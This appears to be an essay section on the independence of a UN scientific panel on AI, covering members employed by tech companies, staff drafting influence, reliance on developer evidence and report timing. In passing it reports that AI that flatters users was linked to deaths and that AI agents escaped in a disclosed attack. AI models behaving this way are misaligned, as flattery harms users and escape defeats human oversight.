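Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists their employers as Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. None of the 40 works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

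The main reason to include people who work on the newest models on a panel is that they know things no published paper contains. Academic studies often take a year or more to appear, and the model they tested may be obsolete by then. An engineer from a leading company can tell the panel that a weakness described in its draft disappeared two models ago, or that a danger it treats as hypothetical already worries her colleagues. A panel without such people could make embarrassing mistakes, which companies would use to dismiss the rest of its work.

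The argument for excluding them is that the panel assesses products their employers sell. Oweke points out that some of these employers have been accused of suppressing their own researchers' unfavourable findings. UN rules forbid panel members, like international officials, to take instructions from anyone. But a member who expects to return to a job at Meta would know without instructions which sentences Meta would dislike, and no rule can stop that member from worrying about a promotion.

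Inside knowledge is also less useful to a panel than it looks, because an employee's confidentiality agreement covers the unpublished facts that would help most. An engineer on the panel can hint that a sentence in the report is out of date but often can't explain why. Her colleagues then have to trust her or ignore her. If they trust her, they change a public report on the basis of an unattributed company secret that no reader can check.

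Excluding employees, however, would not make the panel independent of the industry. Companies fund a large share of AI research, and many professors use company money or computers. The July report also does not read like the work of a captured panel. It linked AI that flatters its users to documented deaths, even though four company employees were on the panel. Those employees may still have softened other passages, but outsiders cannot tell because the panel publishes no drafts.

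WHO's cancer research agency uses a compromise that would suit AI panels. When it evaluates a chemical, scientists who have relevant knowledge but also a conflict of interest can attend as "invited specialists". They answer questions and correct errors, but they don't write the sections on cancer or take part in the verdict. An AI panel could invite engineers from all the leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, on the same terms and publish what they told it. It would hear from more companies than it does now without giving any of them a vote. It would also lose some good members, since people may be less willing to spend months on a report if they can't help decide what it says.

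Companies can also express their views outside the panel. According to Common Dreams, the UN's telecommunications agency was due to convene a separate commission on AI a week after the panel's report came out, with executives from Amazon and Anthropic among its members. Salesforce's chief executive co-chairs the commission, while the company's chief scientist sits on the scientific panel. The telecommunications agency also lends staff to the panel. Executives on the commission clearly speak for their companies, but separating it from the panel is useful only if readers can tell the two bodies apart.

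### What the supporting staff can change

The panel's members met for the first time on 3 March and published less than four months later. They held one three-day meeting in Madrid and more than 60 online, and most of them had other jobs. Ressa said they had roughly a month to argue over the substance. In these conditions, whoever drafts the text has a good deal of influence, because tired people rarely rewrite a reasonable draft.

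Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing. They report to the panel on content and wording, and to the university on administrative matters. This is a thoughtful arrangement, but the university still decides whether to keep employing them. Nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN, including its agencies for telecommunications, culture and industrial development. Oweke describes UN bodies competing for mandates and shrinking donations. A rapporteur can help an employer without distorting anything. If the notes of a meeting give two pages to training programmes and two lines to testing models, the next draft will probably have a similar balance, and the agency that runs training programmes will have a better case for funding.

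According to Oweke, governments wanted the secretariat to give only practical help and were unwilling to put it under the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office coordinates it anyway. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and no public evidence contradicts this. Tucker and colleagues want a firmer separation because the office has its own policies to promote.

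The choice of evidence is harder to keep neutral, because so much of it comes from the companies. The report warns that developers often test their own systems, yet Tucker and colleagues found that its claims about AI's abilities rest heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. For example, flyingpenguin's blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* says that the report's box on dangerous hacking abilities bases its claims about Anthropic's Mythos model on two Anthropic pages and a post by a partner in Anthropic's security programme. This complaint concerns one box in a report with 386 references, but someone chose those three sources, and a staff member with a week to fill a box will naturally use what a company has already written up clearly.

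The timing of reports may matter most. The report cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continues, the tasks will be about 2.7 to 5.7 times as long by the time the panel presents its next report, ten months after this one. On a six-year cycle like the IPCC's, they would be more than a thousand times as long, even at the slower rate. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack about three weeks after the July report came out, so governments were soon discussing an escape by AI agents that the report could not have covered.

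The panel can publish short briefs between its annual reports, which would help with this. The briefs would also give the staff more influence, because staff can prepare one subject sooner than another and because, as Oweke notes, the briefs get less scientific scrutiny. The European Union has already suggested topics, including cybersecurity and AI's effects on children. If the secretariat has enough people for only two briefs before May, the order in which it gathers evidence may determine which two topics the briefs cover.

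The IPCC has a simple remedy for much of this. Once a report is finished, it publishes the earlier drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can see who asked for a change and how the scientists answered. The UN panel could do the same and include its staff's suggestions. Some members live under governments that punish criticism and might say less if their names were published with their comments, so the panel could leave out members' names but still publish those of agencies and companies.
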